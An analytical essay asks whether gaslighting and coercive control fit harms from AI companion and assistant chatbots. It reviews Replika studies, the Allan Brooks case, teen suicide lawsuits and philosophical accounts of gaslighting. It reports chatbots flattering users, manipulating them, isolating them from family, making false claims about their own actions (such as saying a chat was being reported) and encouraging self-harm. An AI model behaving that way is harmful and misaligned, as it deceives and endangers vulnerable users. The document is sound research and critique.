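# Gaslighting, coercive control and AI chatbots: do concepts of relational abuse fit the harms?

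## The two concepts, the chatbots and the question

Gaslighting and coercive control are kinds of abuse between people. Gaslighting means getting someone to doubt their own ability to perceive, remember, reason or react properly. Coercive control is a continuing pattern of conduct, such as isolation, intimidation and regulation of daily life, that subordinates one person to another. In the last few years, users, lawyers and scholars have started to apply both terms to AI chatbots. The legal scholar Claire Boine said in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, first published in May 2025, that some of what virtual companions do "would be considered abusive in a human-to-human relationship."

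Boine signed up to Replika, an app in which the user creates a virtual friend or partner. About two minutes after she downloaded it, she received a message: "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" Her doctoral thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), recounts how she posed as a man named John and wrote that he might delete the app because his wife disliked the romantic messages. The app replied that it was surprising the wife valued monogamy. The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues analysed nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021, in which some other users had already described their companion as behaving like an abusive partner.

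The remark is only that if a person did this, we would call it abuse. That is true as long as the chatbot's messages resemble an abuser's, and some clearly do. But resemblance alone doesn't make a message abusive, because "I miss you" can be sweet or menacing depending on who sends it, how often, and what happens if the other person doesn't answer. The claim that a chatbot's user is literally in an abusive relationship is stronger. It requires that the messages add up over time to the kind of conduct the abuse concepts describe, that the user is worse off for it, and that someone or something fills the role of the abuser.

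### Where the two concepts come from

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light*, which opened in London in 1938 and was filmed in 1940 and, more famously, in 1944. A husband wants his wife to believe that she is going mad, and when she notices the gaslights dimming he implies that she is imagining it. He dims them by accident, by lighting lamps upstairs while he hunts for jewels, but his denial is deliberate. The psychological sense first appeared in print in 1961, according to Hilton (2021), in *From gaslighting to electricity, to gaslighting and social media*, and in 1969 the psychiatrists Russell Barton and Tony Whitehead introduced doctors to "the gas-light phenomenon" in *The Lancet*. Their cases, which Dickson, Ireland and Birch (2023) summarize in *Gaslighting and its application to interpersonal violence*, were plots to get someone into a psychiatric hospital.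 Two men arrived there accused of violence, while their wives were hiding affairs, and a nursing-home administrator secretly gave an elderly resident laxatives before her admission. These schemes depended mainly on fooling the doctor, and the victim's self-doubt became central to the concept later. Calef and Weinshel (1981), in *Some Clinical Consequences of Introjection*, gave a psychoanalytic account in which the gaslighter pushes unwanted feelings onto the victim, who takes them in. Everyday use has since become much broader. In 2022 Wise, in *Sixty seconds on . . . medical gaslighting*, defined the word as any emotional abuse that makes people question their own grasp of reality. Merriam-Webster made it the word of that year after searches rose by 1,740%, a figure that Adair (2025) cites in *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the academic definitions. Scholars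 still disagree about whether gaslighting has to be intentional. The older clinical literature tended to assume that it did, and *The gaslight syndrome* (1982) lists a "deliberate attempt" to have the spouse declared mentally ill among the essential features.

The concept of coercive control comes from activism. In the 1970s the battered women's movement opened refuges in Britain and the United States, and many of the women who came to them described abuse that a count of assaults would miss, by husbands who held all the money, cut them off from friends and checked where they had been. In 1984 the Domestic Abuse Intervention Project in Duluth, Minnesota, turned such accounts into a diagram, the Power and Control Wheel. Power and control are at the hub, eight groups of tactics form the spokes (among them isolation, intimidation, economic abuse and emotional abuse), and physical and sexual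 violence form the rim. Making a woman think she is crazy is listed under emotional abuse, so on the wheel gaslighting is one tactic within a larger pattern. The best-known theoretical account of that pattern is the 2007 book *Coercive Control* by Evan Stark, a sociologist and social worker. It treats coercive control as an attack on a person's liberty more than as a string of violent incidents.

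The two concepts therefore call for different evidence. A page of chat might be enough to show an attempt at gaslighting, but showing coercive control requires evidence of how someone's life has gone over months or years.

### How a chatbot is made

Every current chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that developers have adjusted, using an enormous body of text, to predict what comes next. At this stage, the model will plausibly continue any text it receives. Its training text includes many love letters, quarrels and portrayals of jealous husbands, so it can continue those too.

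Developers then tune the model. In the standard method, people compare and rate alternative replies, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers use those predictions as scores for reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. This is optimization, which means repeatedly adjusting a system to do better on a chosen measure. If raters like replies that agree with them, the model drifts toward sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. A company can also choose a measure of use, such as how long people keep talking. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimized it for engagement.

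The user interacts with this model plus text that the product feeds into it. System instructions, which the company writes and the user usually doesn't see, set out how the model should behave. A persona gives it a name, a character and perhaps a history. Memory consists mostly of notes or earlier messages that the product saves and feeds back to the model in the next conversation, while the model itself stays the same until the company updates it. The company can also swap the model and keep the persona. Boine reports that Replika first ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and later on its own model, trained partly on Twitter dialogues. To a user who thinks of the companion as one continuous person, such a change can look as if the companion's feelings have suddenly changed.

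### Companions, assistants and what they earn

A companion chatbot is a product that a company offers as a friend, partner or character with which the user has a continuing relationship. When Boine set up Replika, she chose her companion's name and gender, then whether it would be a friend, sibling, girlfriend, wife or mentor. On Character.AI and CHAI, two other popular services, users can pick from existing personas. An assistant chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a general-purpose product for questions, writing and work.

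In practice the distinction between assistants and companions is unclear, because people turn assistants into companions. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied a Reddit forum of more than 75,000 members for people with AI romantic partners, usually ChatGPT. These users write their own instructions for how the companion should behave, and some move it to a rival company's product when an update spoils it. Knox and colleagues accordingly define a companion by what it does for the person, whatever its designer intended. That definition is sensible for studying harm, but it leaves open how much of a relationship the company designed and how much the user did.

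Most companion apps are free to start. Scientific American puts typical fees at US$10–20 a month, which gives users more control over the companion's looks, traits and sometimes voice. Replika reserves some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying users. Some apps also sell extras, with no obvious limit on spending. Figueroa (2026) mentions a married man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend before his wife found out. The makers of assistants earn mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use the models, and they have begun to add advertising.

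These sources of income give companies different incentives. Under a flat monthly fee, extra hours of conversation use computing power and bring in no revenue, so the company profits by keeping the user subscribed. In-app purchases reward intense feeling, and advertising rewards time spent using the product. "The company profits from engagement" is roughly right for all three, but it doesn't specify which behaviour a given company has a reason to encourage.

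Good usage figures are hard to find. By the companies' own numbers, more than half a billion people had downloaded companion products by the spring of 2025 and tens of millions used them every month, but Boine warns that companies may have an interest in inflating such numbers. Replika's chief executive said in August 2024 that over 30 million people had started a Replika and that active users were "in the millions". CHAI reported 1.8 million daily users in March 2025. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. Tech Policy Press puts the share of teenagers who have ever tried one at 72%.

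Most of this use looks light. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots; 15% logged on daily, 42% a few times a week, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. These shares are rough, because people who volunteer for such surveys are not a random sample. If they are close, though, chatbots rarely dominate their users' daily lives, and the case for applying the abuse concepts has to rest on a minority of users.

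### Harm, pattern and abuser

People discussing abusive chatbots tend to treat three questions as one: whether the user is harmed, whether the pattern is the same as in abuse, and whether there is an abuser. The answer can be yes to some of these and no to others.

When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Jaime Banks, who studies human communication at Syracuse University, heard from dozens of its users and found deep grief among them, although they knew their companion had not been a real person. The closure hurt them, but neither gaslighting nor coercive control describes a business shutting down a product. On Character.AI, by contrast, Boine found a persona named "Abuser husband", with the tagline "Abusive when you don't behave." Someone who picks it has asked for abusive dialogue. The text could match every spoke of the Duluth wheel while the user treats it as fiction and comes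 to no harm.

Whether a companion chatbot harms people also depends on what it is compared with. Knox and colleagues use two baselines for judging whether people are worse off, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, has been running a trial that gives companions to people who have never used one and compares them after three weeks with people who play word puzzles. Her early data showed no harm to social health and, in her words, a "neutral to quite-positive impact." These results address the first baseline for new users over a short time, but they cannot show whether the same people would have done better with a companion that never pleaded with them to stay.

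As for the pattern, users' experience is a reason to take the comparison seriously, but it is not enough to establish it. Clare Huntington, a scholar of family law, says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that people experience these relationships as real, but that she would not treat chatbots like spouses. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) is more willing to apply similar legal consequences, arguing that if an AI system manipulates someone emotionally, the consequences should match those for emotional abuse. It would hold developers accountable and would not treat the system as conscious.

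That leaves the abuser. In a violent marriage nobody has to go looking for one. Behind a chatbot's message there is a model that produced the words, a company that chose what to optimize, and sometimes a user who wrote the persona. It is not obvious that any of them is an intending agent in the relevant sense, meaning someone who acts for the sake of a goal they represent and can be blamed for pursuing it. Four positions have formed around this difficulty:

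- Gaslighting needs someone who aims at it, so a chatbot without aims of its own cannot gaslight anyone, however badly its users fare.
- What makes something gaslighting is its effect on the target's trust in their own mind, so a chatbot can do it with no intention at all.
- The controlling party is the company, which shapes the user's dependence through the product and profits from it.
- The harms are real, but other concepts describe them better, such as sycophancy or the dark pattern, a product design that steers users against their own wishes or interests.

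## Documented cases of users harmed by chatbots

The best evidence of what chatbots have told people is text that researchers gathered in bulk, or a complete transcript that outsiders have read. Court complaints are weaker, because the plaintiff's lawyers choose the passages. Press accounts are often weaker still, because a reporter may see only what a user or a bereaved family chose to show. Most of what the public knows about the famous cases comes from complaints and press accounts. The text gathered in bulk comes mainly from one app, Replika, in versions much cruder than today's companions.

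### Six years of Replika screenshots

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. They downloaded its public posts from March 2017 to March 2023, along with 40,243 images, mostly screenshots of chats. Software extracted the text from the images and used its position on the screen to tell the app's messages from the user's. After dropping images without usable text, the researchers had 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, each paired with the post in which the user had shared it.

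Two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand and identified 13 kinds of harmful behaviour in six categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then coded the other 33,390. The study reports harmful behaviour in 10,371 of the 35,390 excerpts (29.3%). That is probably too high by the researchers' own standard, because they found harm in 454 of the 2,000 hand-coded excerpts (22.7%), and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. At the lower rate, the total would be around 8,000.

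| Category | Instances | Share of harmful instances | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 18.7% | Factual errors and false claims about the app itself |
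| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | Insults and prejudiced remarks |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.4% | Encouraging either, or making light of it |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or hints of it |

The entries closest to gaslighting and coercive control, "control" and "manipulation", together account for 1,004 instances, a little under 3% of all the excerpts. Gaslighting has no separate count because Zhang and colleagues put it under manipulation with emotional blackmail, deception and nudges to buy things. One user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". Another message read "I'll do anything to make you stay with me", and in some chats the app expressed jealousy when users talked about people in their lives. In a milder example, a Replika asked for a necklace after the user had said there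 weren't enough coins for one. The researchers altered details and paraphrased many of the exchanges to protect users' privacy, so the quotations may not be exact.

Disregard makes up more than half of the relational category, and comparing it with abuse looks strained. When a user said that their daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to go back to work. That reply would be cruel coming from a husband, but a language model of that period would produce it by losing track of the conversation. The user was still furious, so the harm may be real even where the resemblance to a cold partner is accidental.

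The study also sorts incidents by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the app took part, which gives the app four possible roles:

- **Perpetrator:** the app starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by insulting the user unprompted.
- **Instigator:** the app brings up something harmful, such as drug use, and encourages the user to do it or makes it seem normal.
- **Facilitator:** the user starts and the app joins in or helps.
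- **Enabler:** the user starts and the app approves, or fails to object.

The abuse concepts fit fairly well when the chatbot acts as a perpetrator and badly when it acts as an enabler. Replika was an enabler when a user praised Heinrich Himmler and it replied that it loved him too. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many incidents fall under each role, though those counts would give a good indication of how much of the material resembles abuse. Users plainly set out to provoke some of the incidents. One popular challenge on the forum was to hand Replika a virtual gun or knife and see what it did.

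People post screenshots they find funny, touching or alarming, so the 29% (or 23%) figure reflects what forum members chose to share and is a poor guide to Replika conversations in general. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they couldn't measure how the messages affected people. They counted an incident as actual harm when the user reported harm or expressed distress, and as potential harm when the message could have led to harm. The excerpts are also only a few turns long, too short to show a continuing pattern of control.

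### Complaints about unwanted sexual advances

In a second study, *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika on the US Google Play Store from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, and kept the 35,105 that a sentiment classifier marked as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human annotators read all 1,040 and rejected 240, leaving 800.

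About 2.3% of the negative reviews, or one in 193 of all the reviews collected, complained of sexual harassment by the app. The true share could be higher. People checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged but, apart from a test set of 500, did not check those it had not flagged. The length limit also removed the most detailed complaints. The figure is a share of reviews, and most users never write one.

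The most common complaint, in 177 of the 800, was that Replika carried on after the user objected. In 106, users said it had asked for or sent unwanted photos. Another 85 described failed safeguards, with the app ignoring the relationship type the user had set or a command to stop. In 93, users described what Namvarpour and colleagues call a "seductive marketing scheme", in which the sexual approach seemed to be part of selling the product.

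Zhang and colleagues found the same thing on Reddit, where people who treated Replika as a friend, some of them minors, reported sexual advances that continued after they had said no. In early 2023, after an outcry, Replika's maker shut down erotic role-play, then restored it for some users about a month later. These unwanted advances are the best-supported harm in the record, reported by two groups of researchers using different material. They are harassment, though, and a person can be harassed without doubting their own mind or losing control over their daily life.

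### Allan Brooks and the mathematics that wasn't there

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a simple question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new branch of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks gave reporters a complete transcript, which is rarer than screenshots. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman went through all of it for their account in The New York Times that August, and reported that he had no history of mental illness.

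Brooks asked ChatGPT for some kind of reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. When he asked whether he sounded crazy, it answered "not even remotely". He finally took the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him there was almost no chance it was real. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it conceded the point. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI who later analysed the transcript, found that ChatGPT had also falsely assured Brooks that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review.

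ChatGPT flattered Brooks, made false statements about reality, and repeatedly talked him out of a doubt that was correct. In the classic gaslighting story, the abuser makes the victim distrust her own sound perceptions. ChatGPT also overcame Brooks's sound judgment, but it did so by telling him how brilliant he was. The entire transcript exists, so nobody can attribute the reassurance to a few unrepresentative excerpts.

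Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. The same lawyers filed six other cases against the company in California on the same day. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward real-world support.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a more recent suit by a Californian who already had bipolar disorder and shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that the product lacked safeguards, drove him deeper into the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) appears to cover the same case, which involves GPT-4o, the model that Brooks had used. The two men's accounts suggest that a delusion of this kind can develop without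 prior illness, though prior illness may make it more dangerous.

### Three deaths

**Sewell Setzer III** was a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, mostly to talk with a persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the chatbots drew her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, strengthened his thoughts of suicide and helped cause his death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

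Kevin Roose of The New York Times published parts of the conversations. When Sewell wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself, the persona answered that it wouldn't let him hurt himself or leave, and added, "I would die if I lost you." Abusive partners use that line to stop someone from leaving. Here it also seems to be an attempt to talk a boy out of suicide, in the voice of a character given to grand declarations. In their last exchange, he told the persona he would come home to her, and it urged him to come as soon as possible. His mother argued that the chatbot encouraged his death. The passage is also consistent with a different but still terrible failure, in which the model continued a love scene and missed what the boy meant.

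Character.AI expressed condolences and announced new safety measures. In court, the defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred all the claims, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of the dockets. The parties settled in January 2026, and Garcia's suit ended that October without a trial.

**Adam Raine**, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint contains the passages that people quote most often as evidence of isolation. After Adam wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see". It said that it had seen everything and was still there, still his friend. In another passage, it told him that it was wise, for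 now, not to open up to his mother about his pain.

Most people would readily call those two messages isolating if a person had sent them to a suicidal boy. The messages present ChatGPT as knowing him better than his family does, and they steer him away from an adult who could have helped. The parties dispute how typical they were of the whole conversation. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the complaint used selected portions that needed more context, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years earlier. Both sides could be quoting accurately, since a conversation lasting months could contain a hundred referrals to a crisis line as well as the advice not to tell his mother.

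**Zane Shamblin**, 23, had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University. He killed himself in July 2025 after talking with ChatGPT for more than four hours. His parents' suit was one of the seven filed that November. According to chat logs in their complaint, he had earlier avoided contacting his mother on her birthday, and ChatGPT told him, "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a 'calendar' said birthday". On his last night, it wrote that it was letting a human take over, but when he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it couldn't. OpenAI gave the same response as it did to Brooks and the other plaintiffs.

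Whether the birthday remark was harmful depends on its context. A friend might say the same to someone with cruel parents, and a therapist might say something close to it. The Shamblins allege that it was one of a series of messages that encouraged their son to keep his distance from his worried family. If so, it did damage regardless of what produced it, but no one can establish that from the remark alone.

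An older case is known only from press reports. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after weeks of talking about climate change with a persona called Eliza on the app Chai. His widow showed the chats to the newspaper La Libre. In one message Eliza wrote that it felt he loved it more than he loved his wife. This may be the published chatbot message that sounds most like a jealous lover, but outsiders know very little about the conversation around it. The company responded to the case by adding a crisis message for users who bring up suicide.

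### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders on 8 January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses the vocabulary of abuse from its second paragraph, accusing the product of encouraging "suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". It also alleges that the company designed characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing." The state initially redacted many of the specific examples, then filed an unredacted version in October 2026. Horwitz (2026) reported on that filing for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

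The newly visible chats, which Kentucky dates to 2025, are harsher than anything in the ChatGPT cases. One chatbot allegedly called a user who felt bad about their looks "ugly as hell" and "a whale", and recommended starvation. Another encouraged a user's thoughts of self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre about a chatbot that had turned aggressive. It had written "you are just a kid who have mental illness, good luck getting help" and told the user to end their life.

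These messages are verbal abuse by any ordinary standard, but they don't obviously support the words "isolation" and "manipulation". The person who wrote to the help centre recognized the chatbot's behaviour as wrong and reported it, so the abuse had not destroyed their trust in their own judgment, at least on that occasion. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. This matters because users write many of the service's characters themselves, and some, like the abusive husband that Boine found, are cruel by design. The filing doesn't give everyone's age, though Kentucky alleges that some were children, and a cruel character can hurt a child even if the child chose it.

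Character.AI did not immediately comment on the new filing. When Kentucky first sued, the company said it would defend "our technology and our commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026). Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, said it had played no role in developing the products. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, but Kentucky says a child can get around the ban with a false birth date. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce the alleged behaviour. One reporter's test of a changed product is weak evidence of how it behaved in 2025, but it suggests that those transcripts should not be used to describe the current service.

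Many more complaints have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced that one of the suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. They use users' relationships with the chatbots as supporting evidence, arguing that the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show OpenAI trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

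### What the cases cannot show

No court has tested most of these allegations. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The families' cases against OpenAI were still pending when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* appeared. Character.AI's settlements do not establish that the families were right, and the terms of its settlement with Garcia are not on the court docket. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so further trials against it may not happen for a long time.

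The companies hold the complete logs, while a plaintiff usually has only the messages on one person's account. The plaintiff quotes the worst of those messages, and the defendant quotes the referrals to a helpline. Outsiders cannot tell from either selection how often a chatbot told someone to confide in it instead of their mother, or what usually came before. That frequency is most of what they would need to know to judge a claim about a pattern of conduct.

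When a user was already ill, it is hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use caused their decline or resulted from it. A therapist had diagnosed Sewell Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder a few months before he died. People who are depressed or becoming manic often withdraw from family and sleep less, and they may talk to a chatbot for much longer than other people do. Heavy use and growing isolation would then appear together even if the chatbot caused neither. But an existing illness does not rule out harm by the chatbot. The plaintiff with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse, and people who are already ill are the users who need a chatbot's warning system to work.

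The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a product has 100 million users and no effect on any of them, roughly 9,000 will still die by suicide every year, and some will have talked to it on their last day. One would therefore expect to find tragic transcripts whether chatbots raise the risk, lower it or have no effect. In several of these cases, the transcripts do show that a chatbot said something no decent person would say to someone in danger. Finding out whether chatbots make users worse off would require data on similar people who used a different product or none, in large enough numbers and for long enough to detect rare disasters. Guingrich's three-week trial with new users was not designed to do that.

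## The view that gaslighting needs someone who aims at it

Over three weeks, ChatGPT talked Allan Brooks out of a doubt he was right to have. A philosopher could accept the whole transcript and still deny that ChatGPT gaslit him. On this view, gaslighting, like murder, is something one person tries to do to another, so a chatbot that isn't trying to do anything to anyone can't gaslight.

The fullest defence of the view is Kate Abramson's *On Gaslighting* (2024), which followed her 2014 article *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting*. Abramson, a philosopher at Indiana University, defines gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries, "consciously or not", to make someone feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are so baseless that they count as crazy. He also wants her to feel incapable of forming sound ones, and to actually be incapable of it. Abramson's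 account is about people, so applying it to a chatbot requires some extrapolation.

### What the gaslighter wants

One of Abramson's main examples is a scene from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, which Spear (2019) quotes at length in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*. Pat, a golfer, has just narrowly lost a tournament, and her fiancé Collier wants her to give up the game and marry him. She says that she has to be in charge of herself, and he asks what good that is. When she asks for time to think it over, he tells her to make sure she doesn't "think it under" and opens his newspaper. She understands that he will leave her if she reaches the wrong conclusion, though he never says so.

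According to Abramson, a gaslighter wants the other person to have no position from which to object, even when, like Collier, he isn't after any jewels. He can't tolerate the possibility of disagreement from certain people, usually those close to him. Winning one argument doesn't help him much, because his target could start another. But if she comes to think that her judgment is worthless, nothing she says will count as a challenge, even in her own eyes. In a line from the 2014 article that Spear quotes, she "has nowhere left to stand from which to disagree". According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, *On Gaslighting*, Abramson traces this need to the gaslighter's anxiety, insecurity about his competence and sense of powerlessness.

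Getting the target to agree is therefore not enough. In the first chapter of the book, also published in Turkish as *Gerçekliği Çarpıtmanın ve Manipülasyonun Karanlık Sanatı* (2024), Abramson illustrates this with a scene from the 1944 film. Gregory hides a picture, insists that his wife Paula took it, and sends her upstairs to find it. She finds it and still says that she never moved it. She ends up on the floor in tears, unsure whether she is losing her mind, but she hasn't come to believe his story. Abramson argues that believing it would give her a way out of feeling crazy. This is how gaslighting differs from brainwashing, which replaces one set of beliefs with another. Brooks believed what ChatGPT told him, so he looks much more like a convert than like Paula.

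### Why it has to happen between people

A woman who is secretly drugged to make her feel that she is going mad may end up in a state like Paula's. Abramson wouldn't call this gaslighting, because gaslighting works through what people say and do to each other. It also takes time. In another of her examples, a careless man steps on a woman's foot for the fiftieth time and she shouts at him. A bystander who saw only the last step tells her that she is overreacting. He is wrong, but he isn't gaslighting her, and she can correct him by mentioning the other forty-nine times. Many of a chatbot's bad corrections are probably like the bystander's, made without knowing the background.

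Some philosophers think people can gaslight unintentionally, by wrongly doubting what someone tells them. Abramson replies that wrongful doubt is too loosely linked to a shattered mind for this to be right. She gives the example of the many people online who dismiss what women in philosophy report about sexism in the field. They annoy her and she ignores them, but they have never made her doubt her sanity. If a gaslighter aims to shatter someone's mind, his actions are obviously connected to the state we call being gaslit. Without that aim, the state is at best a typical effect of wrongful doubt, and someone would have to show that it is typical. It seems fair to ask for the same evidence about chatbots, since a false correction from one could well irritate many users and unsettle only a few.

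Abramson also rejects "structural gaslighting", the idea that social structures can make marginalized people feel crazy. Nora Berenstain's *Structural Gaslighting* defends the idea, and opens with Elena Ruíz's remark that the usual paradigm of gaslighting "provides cover for the structural dimensions". Berenstain and Ruíz worry that if we look only for villains like Gregory, we will miss how institutions teach people to distrust what they know about their own oppression. According to Publishers Weekly's review *On Gaslighting* (2023), Abramson replies partly that gaslighting refers to interactions between people. But she accepts that social structures help gaslighters by keeping alive prejudices they use, such as the belief that women are hysterical.

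A language model is in some ways closer to a social structure than to a husband. It can tell a woman that she is too emotional without anyone having chosen to use the phrase on her, so on Abramson's account it is not a gaslighter. A person could still use a chatbot to gaslight someone. If a jealous man set up his wife's companion app with hidden instructions to contradict her memories, he would be gaslighting her, and the chatbot would be his instrument, as the hidden picture was Gregory's.

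### Spear, Bagnoli and McDonald

Spear agrees with Abramson that a gaslighter wants his victim to change her attitude toward herself, and makes this goal a necessary condition of gaslighting. Killing a critic or ruining her reputation would also end her objections, but without this goal it wouldn't be gaslighting. They disagree about his methods. Abramson thinks the pressure comes from threats, open or implied, like Collier's. Spear thinks false evidence can be enough, as it largely is for Gregory, if the victim trusts the gaslighter as a judge of how things are. When he says "that's crazy", he is implicitly claiming to see the situation better than she does. Chatbots closely fit Spear's description of the methods, because they produce false evidence fluently and many users treat them as authorities.

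Carla Bagnoli's *Normative Isolation* (2023) centres its account of gaslighting on domination. The gaslighter appears to be having an ordinary argument, in which people offer evidence and answer each other's reasons, but he uses it to destroy the victim's sense that her claims deserve a hearing. According to Bagnoli, a person who gives in to a coercive threat may lose a great deal and still respect herself, while the victim of gaslighting accepts the gaslighter's verdict that she doesn't count. He also has to cut her off from people who could correct that verdict. Like Abramson, Bagnoli dislikes purely structural explanations, even for the second film she discusses, *Philomena*, in which nuns persuade an unmarried mother that she is unfit to raise her son. The convent and its doctrine matter a lot in that story, but they affect Philomena through particular people who blame and shame her.

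Lucy McDonald (2024), in *Communicative Gaslighting*, sets a weaker requirement. On her account, the gaslighter must misrepresent something intentionally, and the misrepresentation must function to undermine the target's trust in her own faculties, but he doesn't need to want that result. McDonald is mainly interested in people who misrepresent what someone said or meant. In *Animal Farm*, for example, the pigs start sleeping in beds and secretly add "with sheets" to the rule against it. Their spokesman, Squealer, then tells the other animals that a pile of straw is a bed too, so the rule could never have been against beds. He makes them doubt both their memory and their grasp of an ordinary word.

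A chatbot might contradict an earlier statement of its own that is still on the screen and, when the user points this out, tell her that she misread it. On McDonald's account, an honest mistake is not gaslighting, so whether this case counts depends on whether the model misrepresented its earlier message intentionally. "Honest mistake" is an odd description too, because the earlier message was part of the text the model was working from.

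The table breaks the four accounts into conditions. "In form" means a chatbot can produce the right kind of text, whatever one thinks is behind it.

| Account | Condition | Could a chatbot meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abramson | Tries to make the target feel unable to judge or react soundly, and to make this true | Only if it can have such an aim |
| | Demands agreement, backed by an open or implied threat | In form |
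| | Acts through dealings between people, over a period of time | Over time, yes; between people, no |
| Spear | Has the goal of destroying the target's standing to challenge him, by changing how she sees herself | Only if it can have such a goal |
| | Uses manipulation, false evidence or both | In form |
| | Has the target's trust as a judge of how things are | Yes |
| Bagnoli | Aims at domination | Only if it can have such an aim |
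| | Distorts the exchange of reasons | In form |
| | Gets the victim to acquiesce, through a loss of self-respect | Yes, since this is a fact about the victim |
| | Isolates her from people who could correct the picture | Possibly |
| McDonald | Misrepresents something intentionally | Disputed |
| | The misrepresentation functions to undermine self-trust | Possibly |

A chatbot can use most of the methods that the four accounts describe. The case against calling it a gaslighter therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that it lacks the required aim or, in McDonald's account, the intention to misrepresent.

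### Aims that the gaslighter would deny

Many human gaslighters would deny having the aim, which is awkward for this view. Collier probably thinks he is being kind. The sociologist Paige Sweet, who has interviewed victims, says in Michigan Public's *Are you sure you know what 'gaslighting' is?* (2026) that gaslighters don't necessarily act out of pure malice, and that gaslighting is more often a defence mechanism for wielding power. Bagnoli allows that a gaslighter may deceive himself and believe he is protecting his victim. She says her argument doesn't depend on gaslighting being an intentional act, but she still makes domination its constitutive aim, so a gaslighter must have that aim even if he is unaware of it.

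Abramson's solution is the phrase "consciously or not". In the 2014 article, she suggests that the aim can exist as "basic or underlying desires" that the gaslighter doesn't recognize. McDonald objects that such desires are hard for anyone to discover, including the person who has them, so it will often be impossible to tell whether gaslighting took place. She therefore prefers to ask how the behaviour functions.

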